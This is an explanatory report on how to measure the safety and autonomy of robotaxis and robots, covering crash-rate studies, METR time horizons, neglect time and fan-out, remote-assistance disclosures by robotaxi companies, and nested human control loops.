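Driving offers the best evidence, because hundreds of millions of people do it and governments record many of their failures. The newest independent study of crash rates is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that insurers fund. It compared the driverless taxis of Waymo, Google's sister company, with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024. The taxis covered about 50 million miles with no human driver on board, and people drove about 222 billion miles.

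Teoh and colleagues compared driverless taxis with human drivers in the same cities and years, leaving out freeways, which the taxis did not use. Matching the crashes was harder because federal rules made companies report almost any contact, while human drivers report only about half of their crashes to the police. The three researchers therefore read the companies' accounts and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident if the car had not carried expensive sensors or a famous company's name.

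| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that a person would report | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| With an injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
| Running into the car in front | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower |
| Being hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% lower |

The last difference could be due to chance, but the others are too large for that. Waymo's overall rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 3 per cent higher in Austin, though the Austin figure is based on two crashes.

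A different definition of a crash could have reversed the result. The researchers' sample contained 372 driverless Waymo incidents, of which they judged 25 definitely reportable and 39 possibly so. The published rate is based on these 64. Counting only the 25 would have put Waymo's rate at about 0.5 per million miles, 88 per cent below the human rate, while counting all 372 would have put it at about 7.4, or 83 per cent above. Using all 372 would be unfair, because it would include scratches for the taxis but only police-reported crashes for people. Still, the result depends on the researchers' judgement of which incidents were reportable, which they call perhaps the study's main limitation.

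Some outcomes are too rare to compare. Waymo had no fatal crashes in these 50 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about 1.1 on average over the same distance, so a fleet no safer than people would have had none about a third of the time.

Empty cars also distort the injury figures. About half of the Waymo taxis in the reportable crashes had nobody inside who could be injured. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured this effect for all US operators. Someone was injured in 28 per cent of the driverless cars' more serious crashes and in 66 per cent of the human drivers'. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, their figure rose to 44 per cent, so empty cars explained about 42 per cent of the gap. The public still benefits from having fewer injuries, but this part of the benefit doesn't come from better driving.

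Jang found a similar problem with towing. Companies send a tow truck for a car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. When Jang counted any tow as a sign of a serious crash, driverless cars seemed to have ten times the human share of reversing crashes. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes remained.

Waymo's own, newer figures cover a larger distance, 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to June 2026. Waymo reports that its taxis had 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury than an average driver would have had, and 95 per cent fewer with a serious injury or death. The method follows an earlier peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). Waymo adjusts the human crash rate to match the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, and raises the human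 rate for injury crashes to allow for those that people never report.

These adjustments make a large difference in San Francisco. Waymo puts the human rate there at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Allowing for unreported crashes would raise 1.27 only to about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from geography, since Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area and Waymo's taxis spend more of their time on crowded streets. Waymo's approach is reasonable, but a reader can't tell from "90 per cent fewer" how much that figure depends on the adjustments. A deliberately harsh check compares Waymo's own rate of 0.67, which includes injuries not reported to the police, with the lower human rate of 1.27. Waymo's rate is still 47 per cent lower.

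Waymo's cars do seem to crash less often than human drivers in the places where they operate, though the size of the advantage is uncertain. Other operators don't publish enough mileage for anyone to calculate their crash rates, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). A system's SAE level doesn't show how safely it drives. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware.Universe, free driving software that is also at level 4, in simulation and on a track. It crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. Crash rates also don't measure autonomy directly, since Waymo's staff can advise its cars remotely.

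### The average driver and the careful one

The human average in these studies includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues accept that they compared the taxis' driving with how people drive, not with how well a person could drive. They consider both comparisons legitimate.

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles designed to make self-driving vehicles reach a level of safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers". This wording resembles the test for the offence of careless driving, which is driving below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. The Act also aims for roads to be safer with the vehicles than without them. The American studies are relevant to this second aim because they compare the taxis with existing traffic.

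The first aim is much harder to check. Calculating a crash rate requires the number of miles driven, and nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Waymo gives this as its reason for not publishing such a comparison, although it does use a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the danger in its work on avoiding collisions.

Waymo's crash rate in the IIHS study is 32 per cent of the average, so careful drivers would have to crash less than a third as often as average drivers to beat it. If they crashed half as often, Waymo's rate would still be 36 per cent below theirs. Insurance data give only a partial check, because they allow a comparison with drivers of the newest cars, who are not necessarily careful. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo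 miles in which injury claims were 92 per cent lower than for all drivers and 90 per cent lower than for drivers of the newest cars.

A good average may not be enough to meet the British standard. A court that tries a person for careless driving looks at what the driver did on one occasion, and a clean record over the previous 20 years is no defence. If regulators read the Act the same way, a car that rarely crashed but sometimes drove into a plainly flooded street could fail, because no careful driver would do that. The same car could pass if they read "level of safety" as a crash rate.

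### Rating a machine by how long its tasks take a person

Evaluators of software agents now often use human time as the unit of difficulty. METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes by itself half the time. In its simplest form, the calculation assumes that the probability of success is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}},$$

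where $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the model's horizon and $\beta$ shows how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$, the probability is one half. With METR's typical $\beta$ of 0.6, a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds at 65 per cent of half-hour tasks and at 92 per cent of tasks that take a person just under four minutes.

In a correction published by METR (2026), one of the method's main developers explains that the result is the amount of human labour a model can replace at that success rate. People often misread it as the time a machine can work alone, but the developer notes that models usually finish much faster than people do.

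METR has applied the idea to robots, though only roughly. For Tesla's driver-assistance system, it treated an hour of driving without the driver taking over as success at a one-hour task. If takeovers happen at a constant rate, with an average of $k$ minutes between them, the horizon is $k \ln 2$, or about 42 minutes when $k$ is 60. The Tesla system's horizon had been doubling about every 20 months, compared with two to six months for software and reasoning tasks. METR warns that drivers may switch the system on only where they expect it to work well. METR also calculated horizons for a simulated robot arm on 18 tasks, using the length of the demonstrations supplied with the test as the human time instead of timing anyone.

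The inspection robot's horizon varies considerably with the curve chosen. If four of its correct readings needed the operator's help, as assumed earlier, it reads 80 per cent of the gauges correctly by itself. The inspector takes about a minute to read each gauge. METR's formula with a $\beta$ of 0.6 gives the robot a horizon of five minutes. But if every gauge carries the same independent risk of error, the chance of reading three in a row correctly is $0.8^3$, or 51 per cent, which puts the horizon at about three minutes.

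A deeper problem is that human time has to predict difficulty, and METR found that it sometimes doesn't. For questions about videos, METR used the video's length in place of human time, but length had little to do with how often models answered correctly. Robots may show the opposite pattern to software agents, because some of the hardest physical tasks are the shortest. Catching a falling test tube takes a person about a second but is hard for a robot, while an hour-long patrol down an empty corridor may be easy. Mistakes are also more serious for robots, because a program that fails half the time can try again, but a robot can't undo dropping a test tube. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) lists limited reaction time and irreversible consequences among the constraints that separate robots from software agents.

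### General-purpose robots against the clock

The same work reports that, within weeks of the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, general-purpose AI models with suitable control software matched or beat purpose-trained robot software on many tests. These tests compared machines with each other, and comparisons with people taking the same test in real time can give very different results.

*Action Windows Are Inherently Temporal* (2026) describes a set of handling tasks that a robot must finish before an opportunity passes. Human operators scored 85.4 per cent overall, and 67.2 per cent when the event came suddenly. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored zero. The testers then reduced the time the agent's computation used up, without speeding up its movements. It scored 23.3 per cent at a setting of 10 and 46.1 per cent at 100.

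Much of the agent's failure therefore came from slowness rather than from not knowing what to do. The zero also understates its progress, because on tasks built around a single event, a robot that completed the first step and then ran out of time got no credit. The difference between slow thinking and poor judgement matters for forecasts, because faster chips would help only with slow thinking, though it may not matter to someone standing next to the robot. Speed was not the agent's only problem, since even at a setting of 100 it reached little more than half the human score.

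Many robot studies still don't compare the robot with a person. *MOTIO* (2026) reports that a G1, a humanoid robot, picked up a bottle, carried it to a bin and dropped it in without a second attempt, in 101.8 seconds. In simulation, the robot finished the task in all 31 room layouts. Those are good success rates, but nobody timed a person doing the task in the same office. Most people would probably need well under half a minute, but readers have to rely on that guess to compare the robot's speed with a person's.

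### The inspection robot and the inspector

The inspection robot has a proper baseline, and the verdict still depends on the measure.

| | Robot | Inspector | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct readings out of 40 | 36 | 38 | Inspector |
| Length of the round | 60 min | 40 min | Inspector |
| Human time used | 6 min | 40 min | Robot |
| Correct readings per minute of the round | 0.60 | 0.95 | Inspector |
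| Correct readings per minute of human time | 6.0 | 0.95 | Robot |

A plant that must check every gauge within 45 minutes of an alarm has to send the inspector. On a routine night round, the robot's extra 20 minutes don't matter, and the manager is giving up some accuracy to save labour. The robot saves 34 minutes of human time but misreads two more gauges. Saving 17 minutes per extra mistake is worthwhile for rainwater tanks but far too risky for boilers.

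The six minutes cover only the operator's calls. If a technician spends another 34 minutes per round charging, cleaning and repairing the robot, the saving disappears.

The difference in accuracy is also less certain than the difference in labour. A difference of two readings out of 40 could easily be luck. To reliably detect a true gap between 90 and 95 per cent, the plant would need about 430 readings each from the robot and the worker, or 11 rounds. It would need more if the robot fails on the same badly placed gauge every time, because repeating that reading adds little new information.

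The choice of inspector could completely change the result. Suppose a new employee takes 70 minutes on a first round and reads 35 gauges correctly. The same robot is more accurate and faster than that employee and requires less human time, so a supplier could truthfully advertise that it outperforms a human inspector on all three measures.

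## Measuring how much the robot needs its operator

The inspection robot takes six minutes of its operator's attention in an hour, but how much other work the operator can do also depends on how those minutes are divided. A single six-minute call would leave 54 minutes free. If the same six minutes came as 72 five-second calls, one every 50 seconds, the operator could hardly do anything else. Researchers who want to know how many robots one person can run therefore measure both how long each call lasts and how long the robot works without help between calls.

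### Neglect time and interaction time

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich call robots that need no human help "an interesting but ultimately marginal goal". They prefer robots that make good use of a person's attention, and they propose ways to measure how much attention a robot takes.

A robot usually performs worse the longer its operator ignores it. An assessor sets the lowest acceptable performance for the task. Neglect time is how long the robot's performance stays above that level after the operator turns away. Interaction time is how long the operator must then attend to the robot before it can carry on alone.

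Attention demand is the share of the operator's time that one robot takes:

$$A = \frac{T_I}{T_I + T_N},$$

where $T_I$ is the interaction time and $T_N$ is the neglect time. Fan-out, the number of similar robots that one operator could in principle run at once, is the inverse:

$$F = \frac{1}{A} = \frac{T_I + T_N}{T_I}.$$

The inspection robot calls for help four times in the hour, so each cycle lasts 15 minutes. It works alone for 13.5 minutes of each cycle and gets help for 1.5 minutes, so its attention demand is $A = 1.5/15 = 0.10$ and $F = 10$. A robot that someone steers all the time has a neglect time close to zero, so its attention demand is close to 1 and its operator can run only that robot.

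A designer can raise fan-out without making the robot more useful. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot takes longer to reach the next place where it gets stuck, so its operator can ignore it for longer. If the inspection robot did everything at half speed, its neglect time would be 27 minutes and its fan-out would be 19. But 19 slow robots would read 360 gauges correctly in an hour, the same number as ten robots at the original speed.

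Increasing neglect time can also take more of the operator's time than it saves. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that reasons from a description of the world in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but its operator would spend so long writing the description that attention demand would go up.

Under this definition, a robot should not score better by guessing instead of asking for help, because neglect time ends when performance becomes unacceptable, whether or not the robot calls anyone. If the inspection robot called about one difficult gauge and guessed the other three, the fan-out calculated from its call log would be about 37. But a plant that does not accept wrong readings should end the neglect time at the first wrong guess, which it can do only if somebody checks the readings.

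### Neglecting robots on purpose

In *Measuring the Intelligence of a Robot and its Interface*, Crandall and Goodrich measured how performance falls by having 40 people guide simulated robots through mazes in 120 ten-minute sessions. Each person used two of three control methods. One was a joystick. With the "point-to-point" method, people told the robot what to do at the next junction, such as turn right. With the "scripted" method, they placed a series of markers on a map and the robot followed them.

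The experimenters needed people to neglect the robots, so whenever someone finished helping one robot, the software gave them a second robot to help or two-digit sums to do. It varied how long they stayed away and recorded how fast the first robot approached its goal during that time, as a fraction of the fastest possible approach. It also rated each maze's complexity from 0 to 1, based on the number of junctions and amount of clutter.

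Performance fell with neglect under all three methods. It dropped to zero almost at once with the joystick and fell most slowly with the scripted method. But the joystick brought a robot back to full performance within a few seconds, about ten seconds faster than the other methods.

Robots also performed worse in more complex mazes and took up more of the operator's time, most noticeably with the point-to-point method. Olsen and Goodrich explain why with a simple robot that drives straight until something blocks it. Its neglect time stays the same in a larger field if the trees and rocks are no closer together, but falls if they are closer because the robot gets stuck sooner. Similarly, the inspection robot's neglect time would be shorter in a more cluttered plant, but not in one that was only larger. If extra pipes halved the neglect time to 6.75 minutes, fan-out would drop from 10 to 5.5.

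Fan-out alone doesn't show which method is best. In simple mazes, the point-to-point robots performed better than the scripted ones but needed more attention. Someone with one robot and nothing else to do would probably do better with the point-to-point method, although the scripted method would let an operator run more robots.

Crandall and Goodrich warn that their figures do not apply directly to real robots. *Towards Developing Effective Human-Robot Systems* (Crandall, 2003) describes an earlier experiment that used a real robot, but with only four people. They drove it round a university building while doing arithmetic, once with direct joystick control and once with software that used sonar to help steer. Olsen and Goodrich report that people did many more sums with the software's help.

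Neglect time also depends on the operator. People intervene early if they see a robot heading for a dead end, or if they don't trust it. If a nervous operator left the inspection robot alone for only five minutes at a time and spent 1.5 minutes on it after each interval, the measured fan-out would be 4.3 instead of 10. An assessor can remove the operator's influence by leaving the robot alone in a random place and timing how long it keeps working, but the result then doesn't reflect how people use the robot in practice.

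### Ten robots and one operator

One operator could achieve a fan-out of 10 if the ten inspection robots called for help in strict rotation. Each would need 1.5 minutes of help every 15 minutes, and the operator would finish with one just as the next called. Real calls overlap, so some robots have to wait, and at other times the operator has nothing to do.

A standard queueing model shows the effect by keeping the same average times but assuming that the calls and the periods between them vary at random. The last column gives the number of robots that could do the same work if none ever had to wait.

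| Robots | Operator busy | Average wait per call | Length of a round | Equivalent robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 0.8 min | 63 min | 4.8 |
| 10 | 83% | 3.0 min | 72 min | 8.3 |
| 15 | 98% | 8.0 min | 92 min | 9.8 |
| 10, with 30 seconds to switch | 93% | 6.0 min | 86 min | 7.0 |

With ten robots, each robot waits twice as long for help as the help takes, even though the operator is idle 17 per cent of the time. Adding five more robots adds only as much work as 1.5 robots would do. Fan-out is therefore an upper limit on useful work, and a manager who cares about delays should keep the number of robots well below it.

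The table's last row adds half a minute to each call to cover switching between robots. The operator has to decide which robot to help, then work out where it is and what has gone wrong. Olsen and Goodrich think that working out the robot's situation probably limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots are. Software can choose the next robot, but it may choose badly. A system that always picks the robot making the least progress will keep sending the operator back to one with a broken wheel, even though the operator should abandon that robot.

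The time an operator loses when switching between robots is hard to measure because most of the work is thinking. One solution is to give an operator more robots than anyone could manage, count at regular intervals how many are working acceptably, and use the average as the fan-out. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood then use the fan-out equation to calculate the interaction effort. If an operator kept seven inspection robots working, the equation would give an interaction effort of $13.5/(7-1) = 2.25$ minutes per call. That is 45 seconds longer than the call itself, and the extra time would include switching and waiting.

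Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, studied the delays when pilotless aircraft wait for their operator. An aircraft may wait while the operator solves its problem, while the operator is busy with another aircraft, or because the operator has lost track of the situation and not noticed that the aircraft needs help. Including these waits lowered the predicted number of simulated aircraft that one person could supervise by up to 67 per cent, mainly because operators lost track of the situation.

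Cummings and Mitchell also considered "management by exception", a more automated approach in which people step in only when something goes wrong. This should reduce queues, but the predicted number still fell by 36 per cent because operators needed time to understand what was happening. As a rough guide, the same reductions would take the inspection robot's fan-out from 10 to about 3 or 6.

Donmez, Pina and Cummings, in *Evaluation Criteria for Human-Automation Performance Metrics*, object that Olsen and Goodrich's measures describe the robot and leave out how well the person performs, though human limits are often the bottleneck. The objection seems fair, because an operator who gives advice in 1.5 minutes could produce an attention demand of 0.10 whether the advice is good or bad.

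### Counting interventions

In 2006, Steinfeld, Fong and colleagues proposed a shared set of measures in *Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction*, because research groups were using measures that could not be compared. They included fan-out and recommended neglect tolerance, which describes how a robot's performance falls when its operator neglects it, as an overall measure of autonomy. They warned that neglect tolerance mixes task difficulty, the robot's ability, the quality of the controls and the user's skill, so it cannot show why a robot fails.

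For mobile robots, they also suggested counting interventions per hour and comparing the operator's time with the robot's. If an operator spends five minutes entering a plan and the robot then drives for an hour, the ratio is 1 to 12. The inspection robot's ratio is 6 to 54, or 1 to 9. Some military drones of the time would do badly on these measures because each needed several operators.

Steinfeld and colleagues split the time before an intervention into four parts: the time it takes for the request to reach the operator, and then for the operator to notice it, work out what to do, and do it. A plant could use this to find out which part keeps its robots waiting. For example, a faster network would shorten only the time the request takes to arrive, while a louder alarm would only help the operator notice it sooner.

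Counts of interventions are simpler but can be badly misleading. For years, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report "disengagements", when the test driver took over or the software handed back control. Dividing the miles driven by the number of disengagements gave a figure that people used to rank the companies. Gyagenda and Roth's complaint that a company could improve this figure by picking easy routes is correct, and the effect can be large enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles:

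| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway miles per disengagement | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| City miles per disengagement | 1,000 | 800 |
| Miles driven on motorways | 10,000 | 80,000 |
| Miles driven in cities | 90,000 | 20,000 |
| Total disengagements | 91 | 35 |
| Overall miles per disengagement | 1,099 | 2,857 |

Company A's cars are better on both kinds of road, but company B's overall figure is more than twice as good because most of its driving is on motorways.

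The figure also depends on the instructions test drivers receive. A company that tells them to take over at the slightest doubt will report more disengagements than one that tells them to wait, even if the cars are identical. A company that wants a good figure has a reason to make its tests less safe.

Counting disengagements doesn't work when nobody sits behind the wheel. A driverless car that stops and requests advice from a remote worker has no test driver to take over, so it can need help many times a day without recording a disengagement. An assessor has to count the requests for remote help to find out how much the car depends on people.

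### What robotaxi companies disclosed

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles used remote help and how often that help changed what the vehicle did. All seven refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Markey published their replies, including one from Aurora, which makes driverless lorries (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*).

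The companies were more open about the kind of help they give. Aurora's staff can advise a lorry, for instance about an unusual road closure, but cannot steer it. Motional's cars stop and send a plan to a remote worker, who can approve or change it. Waymo's staff answer queries from the car and suggest paths round obstacles. They can also move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, though Waymo had never used this outside training.

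Tesla allows more direct control. Its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph as a last resort. Remote driving would put the car at level 1 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, whereas approving Motional's plan is close to level 5. Counting each as one "remote session" would hide this difference.

Only Waymo gave enough figures for a rough calculation of how much help its cars could be getting. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that provide more than 400,000 rides and drive over four million miles a week. Seventy agents working around the clock provide 705,600 minutes of work a week. Even without pauses, they could give at most about 1.8 minutes of attention per ride on average, or about 11 seconds per mile.

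Waymo's figures are enough to show that people don't steer its cars all the time. The website Human Progress (2026) makes the same point, and contrasts the figures with an earlier Chinese requirement of about one remote operator for every three vehicles. But that requirement was a legal minimum, so it reflects the regulators' caution and doesn't measure how much help the Chinese cars needed.

The ratio of 43 cars per agent includes parked cars, which don't send requests for help. If Waymo's cars average 15 mph, about 1,600 are moving at any moment, or about 23 per agent. Neither figure is Waymo's fan-out. The agents may have enough spare time to handle more cars each, and some of their work, such as checking whether a car is clean, has nothing to do with driving.

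Waymo reduces waiting by sending each request to an available agent with the right training from a shared pool, instead of assigning particular cars to each agent. In the inspection example, the average wait would fall from 3.0 to 2.1 minutes if two operators shared 20 robots instead of looking after ten each.

The companies gave two main reasons for withholding how often their vehicles need help. They consider the figures trade secrets, and some argue that the figures would mislead. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent answers, so the number of requests exaggerates how much help they need. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, says companies count differently.

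Both points about misleading figures are reasonable, but they are reasons to publish better figures rather than none. Markey had already asked for the share of sessions that changed the vehicle's plan, which would exclude the requests that Waymo's cars resolve alone. A common definition would address May Mobility's objection. The developers of AURA, the pavement robot, have already published figures of this kind.

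Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote sessions in 2022 and about 6 per cent by 2026. If the number of other sessions stayed the same, total sessions fell by almost 90 per cent. But the share would also have dropped if other sessions had become much more common, so the figures do not show whether Motional's cars need less help overall.

Markey's report discusses latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the remote worker, at length. Waymo's median is 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines. Tesla, which allows remote driving, gave no figure. Latency matters a great deal for remote driving but much less for advice. Waymo says that a request and its answer take seconds in total, so most of the delay is the time a person needs to look at the scene and decide.

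Quick advice can still be wrong. According to Markey's report, federal investigators found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote worker and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. The companies had said that their vehicles would reject dangerous advice. A simple count of interventions would not distinguish this one from one that prevented an accident.

### When every car calls at once

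On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The requests came so close together that a backlog formed, and some cars waited for answers in already congested streets.

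The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services and that one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the problem an "operational management failure".

Average attention demand could not have predicted this, because a shared cause made the cars call at the same time. In the plant, if steam filled a corridor and all ten inspection robots called at once, the last would wait 13.5 minutes, although their average attention demand over the month might still be close to 0.10.

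Fan-out models usually assume that robots work independently. Crandall and Cummings (2007) state this assumption explicitly. In San Francisco it failed in a second way, because some robotaxis were blocking others. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that someone may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the company handles each car's problem separately.

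A company can prepare for a surge by keeping spare staff or by running fewer cars. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and takes cars out of service if necessary. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the study of waiting times, thinks the power cut showed a need to regulate how companies use remote help. A regulator could ask companies to report the longest wait on their worst day as well as the average.

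### Work that nobody counts

Companies can make a robot seem more autonomous by not mentioning some of the people who help it. Tesla announced in September 2026 that its robotaxis had driven more than a million "unsupervised" miles. "Unsupervised" here means that no safety monitor was in the car (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). Tesla's remote staff were still available to help, and the announcement does not show how often they did.

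Descriptions of who is driving can be just as ambiguous. Waymo told the Senate that its car is always in charge of the driving task. Koopman replies in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a car can be in charge of a task without performing all of it. If a remote worker decides how to get round a blocked lane, that person has done part of the driving, even though the car turns the wheel.

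A car can use remote staff and still be highly autonomous by almost any standard, for example if it needs only ten seconds of advice a day. But a company exaggerates its cars' autonomy if it reports how many miles they drove without reporting how much help they needed, because a car that needs advice at every junction could cover the same distance.

Robotaxis also depend on people other than remote staff. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) describes research suggesting that robotaxi services spread the driver's work across other jobs instead of removing it. Waymo says that its remote agents are a small part of the staff who support its fleet, and that these staff also include mechanics and cleaners.

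Olsen and Goodrich similarly point out that a robot may run for a long time without its operator, but only because its designers keep reprogramming it. They count reprogramming as a form of interaction, and note that the time such a robot runs alone may be a small fraction of the time people spend on it.

Such work can be left out when choosing how many operators to hire, but it has to be included when calculating whether robots save labour. If each inspection robot also took 34 minutes of a technician's time per round, ten robots each starting a round every hour would need 340 minutes of technicians' time an hour. The plant would then need about six technicians as well as its one operator, although the fan-out would still be 10.

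Some of the people who help do not work for the company. Police officers or firefighters may have to move a robotaxi that is stuck in the road, and SFCTA reports that both San Francisco officials and Waymo think the company relies on them too much. Neither the number of remote sessions nor the number of cars per agent includes their time.

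## Keeping people in the control, operation and mission loops

A log of the operator's minutes doesn't show what kinds of decisions the operator made. Six minutes of steering a robot round pipes with a joystick counts the same as six minutes of deciding which gauges can wait until tomorrow, although the steering is much easier to automate. Engineers sort such decisions into nested loops that run at different speeds.

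### Three loops, one inside another

The control loop is the fastest and keeps the robot's motion stable. The operation loop runs around it, choosing routes and carrying out tasks. The mission loop, the outermost and slowest, sets goals, limits and priorities and includes the decision to stop. In the inspection example, the mission loop produces a list of gauges, the operation loop turns the next gauge into a route, and the control loop turns the route into wheel speeds. The timescales below are rough assumptions for that robot.

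| | Control loop | Operation loop | Mission loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cycle takes | Hundredths of a second | Seconds to minutes | An hour to several months |
| Inputs | Wheel speeds, tilt, distance to the nearest object | Map, position, camera picture, list of gauges | Readings so far, staff available, cost of a missed gauge |
| Decisions | How fast to turn each wheel | Which way to go, where to put the camera, when to ask for help | Which gauges to read, where the robot may go, when to abandon a round |
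| Person most likely to take part | Nobody | Operator | Plant manager |

The technical basis is Missy Cummings's model of how people supervise drones. Its innermost loop, motion control, keeps the aircraft in stable flight. The navigation loop gets the aircraft to the right places on time and keeps it out of forbidden areas. In the outermost loop, mission and payload management, someone monitors the sensors and decides how to respond. A further loop, which people attend to only now and then, checks that the machine is working properly.

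These names don't exactly match the other three. A drone's payload is whatever it carries to do its job, often a camera, so pointing a camera at a gauge would belong to Cummings's outermost loop. Here it belongs to the operation loop because it is part of carrying out a task. The phrase "control, operation and mission loop" has no clear single origin, and many engineers use "control loop" for any circuit that measures and corrects something, including a thermostat.

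*Humanwashing* (2026), which examines the history of "in the loop" language, finds a different pair of loops, a control loop and an information loop, in 1995 work by Endsley and Kiris. Someone who hands over the steering but keeps watching has left the control loop but may still be in the information loop.

Specifying which loop is meant can settle an argument about whether a person is in it. *What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean?*, a training card for British defence researchers, gives the example of an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot identifies a hostile aircraft and launches the missile, which then flies to a chosen region, switches on its own radar, finds the aircraft and calculates how to hit it. The pilot is in the loop for the launch but not for the guidance. An article in the Dutch journal Militaire Spectator adds that the usual “loop” phrases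 seem to assume exactly one person. At a plant, an operator and a manager can be in different loops at the same time.

### A blocked corridor

Suppose the inspection robot is driving at one metre per second when it meets a pallet lying across a corridor that leads to six of the 40 gauges.

The control loop has to stop the robot because an operator would react too slowly. If the loop reacts in 0.05 seconds, the robot travels five centimetres before it starts to brake. An operator watching the camera feed might need 1.5 seconds to notice the pallet and press the stop button, and the robot would travel 1.5 metres in that time. People can contribute more by setting a speed limit in advance, so that the robot can always stop within the range of its sensors.

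Even people who seem to steer a robot directly usually leave part of the control loop to the machine. Darvish, Penco and colleagues (2023), in *Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots*, describe systems that copy the operator's movements. The robot's own control loop uses those movements as a reference to work out the commands for each joint.

Once the robot has stopped, finding another route to the gauges is a task for the operation loop. The map shows a detour that takes 12 minutes. The operator can see on the camera feed that a forklift driver is about to move the pallet, so waiting two minutes would be quicker. The robot may compare routes faster than any person, but its map doesn't show what the driver is about to do.

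Suppose that nobody is coming for the pallet and that the detour passes through an area the plant manager has closed to robots. No route satisfies the manager's orders, so a better route planner wouldn't help. In the mission loop, the manager can open the area for one trip, leave the six gauges until the next round, or send the human inspector. The choice depends on why the manager closed the area. One trip may be acceptable if the reason was to keep dust out of the robot's motors, but not if a spark from those motors could ignite gas.

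A failure in an inner loop disables the outer ones. If the robot's wheels are spinning on spilled oil, it can't follow the detour, and the manager's permission to use it doesn't help. For the same reason, an overloaded person must attend to the inner loop first. Someone flying a drone by hand has to keep it in the air before thinking about where it is going or what its camera shows. Many Predator drones have crashed after their operators got these priorities wrong.

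Failures in the outer loops can be harder to notice than a robot stuck on oil. If the manager's list of gauges is out of date, the robot drives as smoothly as before but reads the wrong dials, and this could go unnoticed for months. This is a good reason for people to save their attention for the mission loop, which they can do only if the machine handles the control loop reliably.

Researchers who simulated one person supervising several drones consistently gave motion control to an autopilot. Across these studies, operators managed about four or five aircraft when they had to approve the software's mission decisions. They managed eight to 12 only when software in either the mission or the navigation loop could act unless they vetoed it. Fan-out therefore depends partly on which loops the operator has to work in.

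### From Fitts's list to chess teams

The usual argument for sharing the work is that people and machines are good at different things. In 1951, a committee of the US National Research Council led by the psychologist Paul Fitts compared their strengths as part of planning for air traffic control. People were better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning from particular cases and using judgement. Machines were better at reacting quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine work, calculating, doing many things at once, and storing information briefly before erasing it.

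Designers could use such a list to give each job to people or machines, whichever were better at it. The list fits the innermost and outermost loops quite well, since stabilising a robot requires speed and precision, while setting its goals requires judgement. But some entries are badly out of date. Computers now store far more than people can remember, and they recognise many kinds of pattern more accurately than people do.

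Scharre makes a newer version of the argument in the volume by Williams and Scharre. He expects machines to do best at work that needs speed and precision, or that is repetitive and done in fairly structured surroundings. But he calls their intelligence "brittle", because they often fail badly outside the conditions they were programmed for, whereas people can adapt. He concludes that the best results come from people and machines working together.

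Scharre's model is advanced chess, which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, promoted after losing a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. Each player uses a chess program to evaluate moves and try alternatives. Scharre wrote in 2015 that these mixed teams played better chess than people or machines alone.

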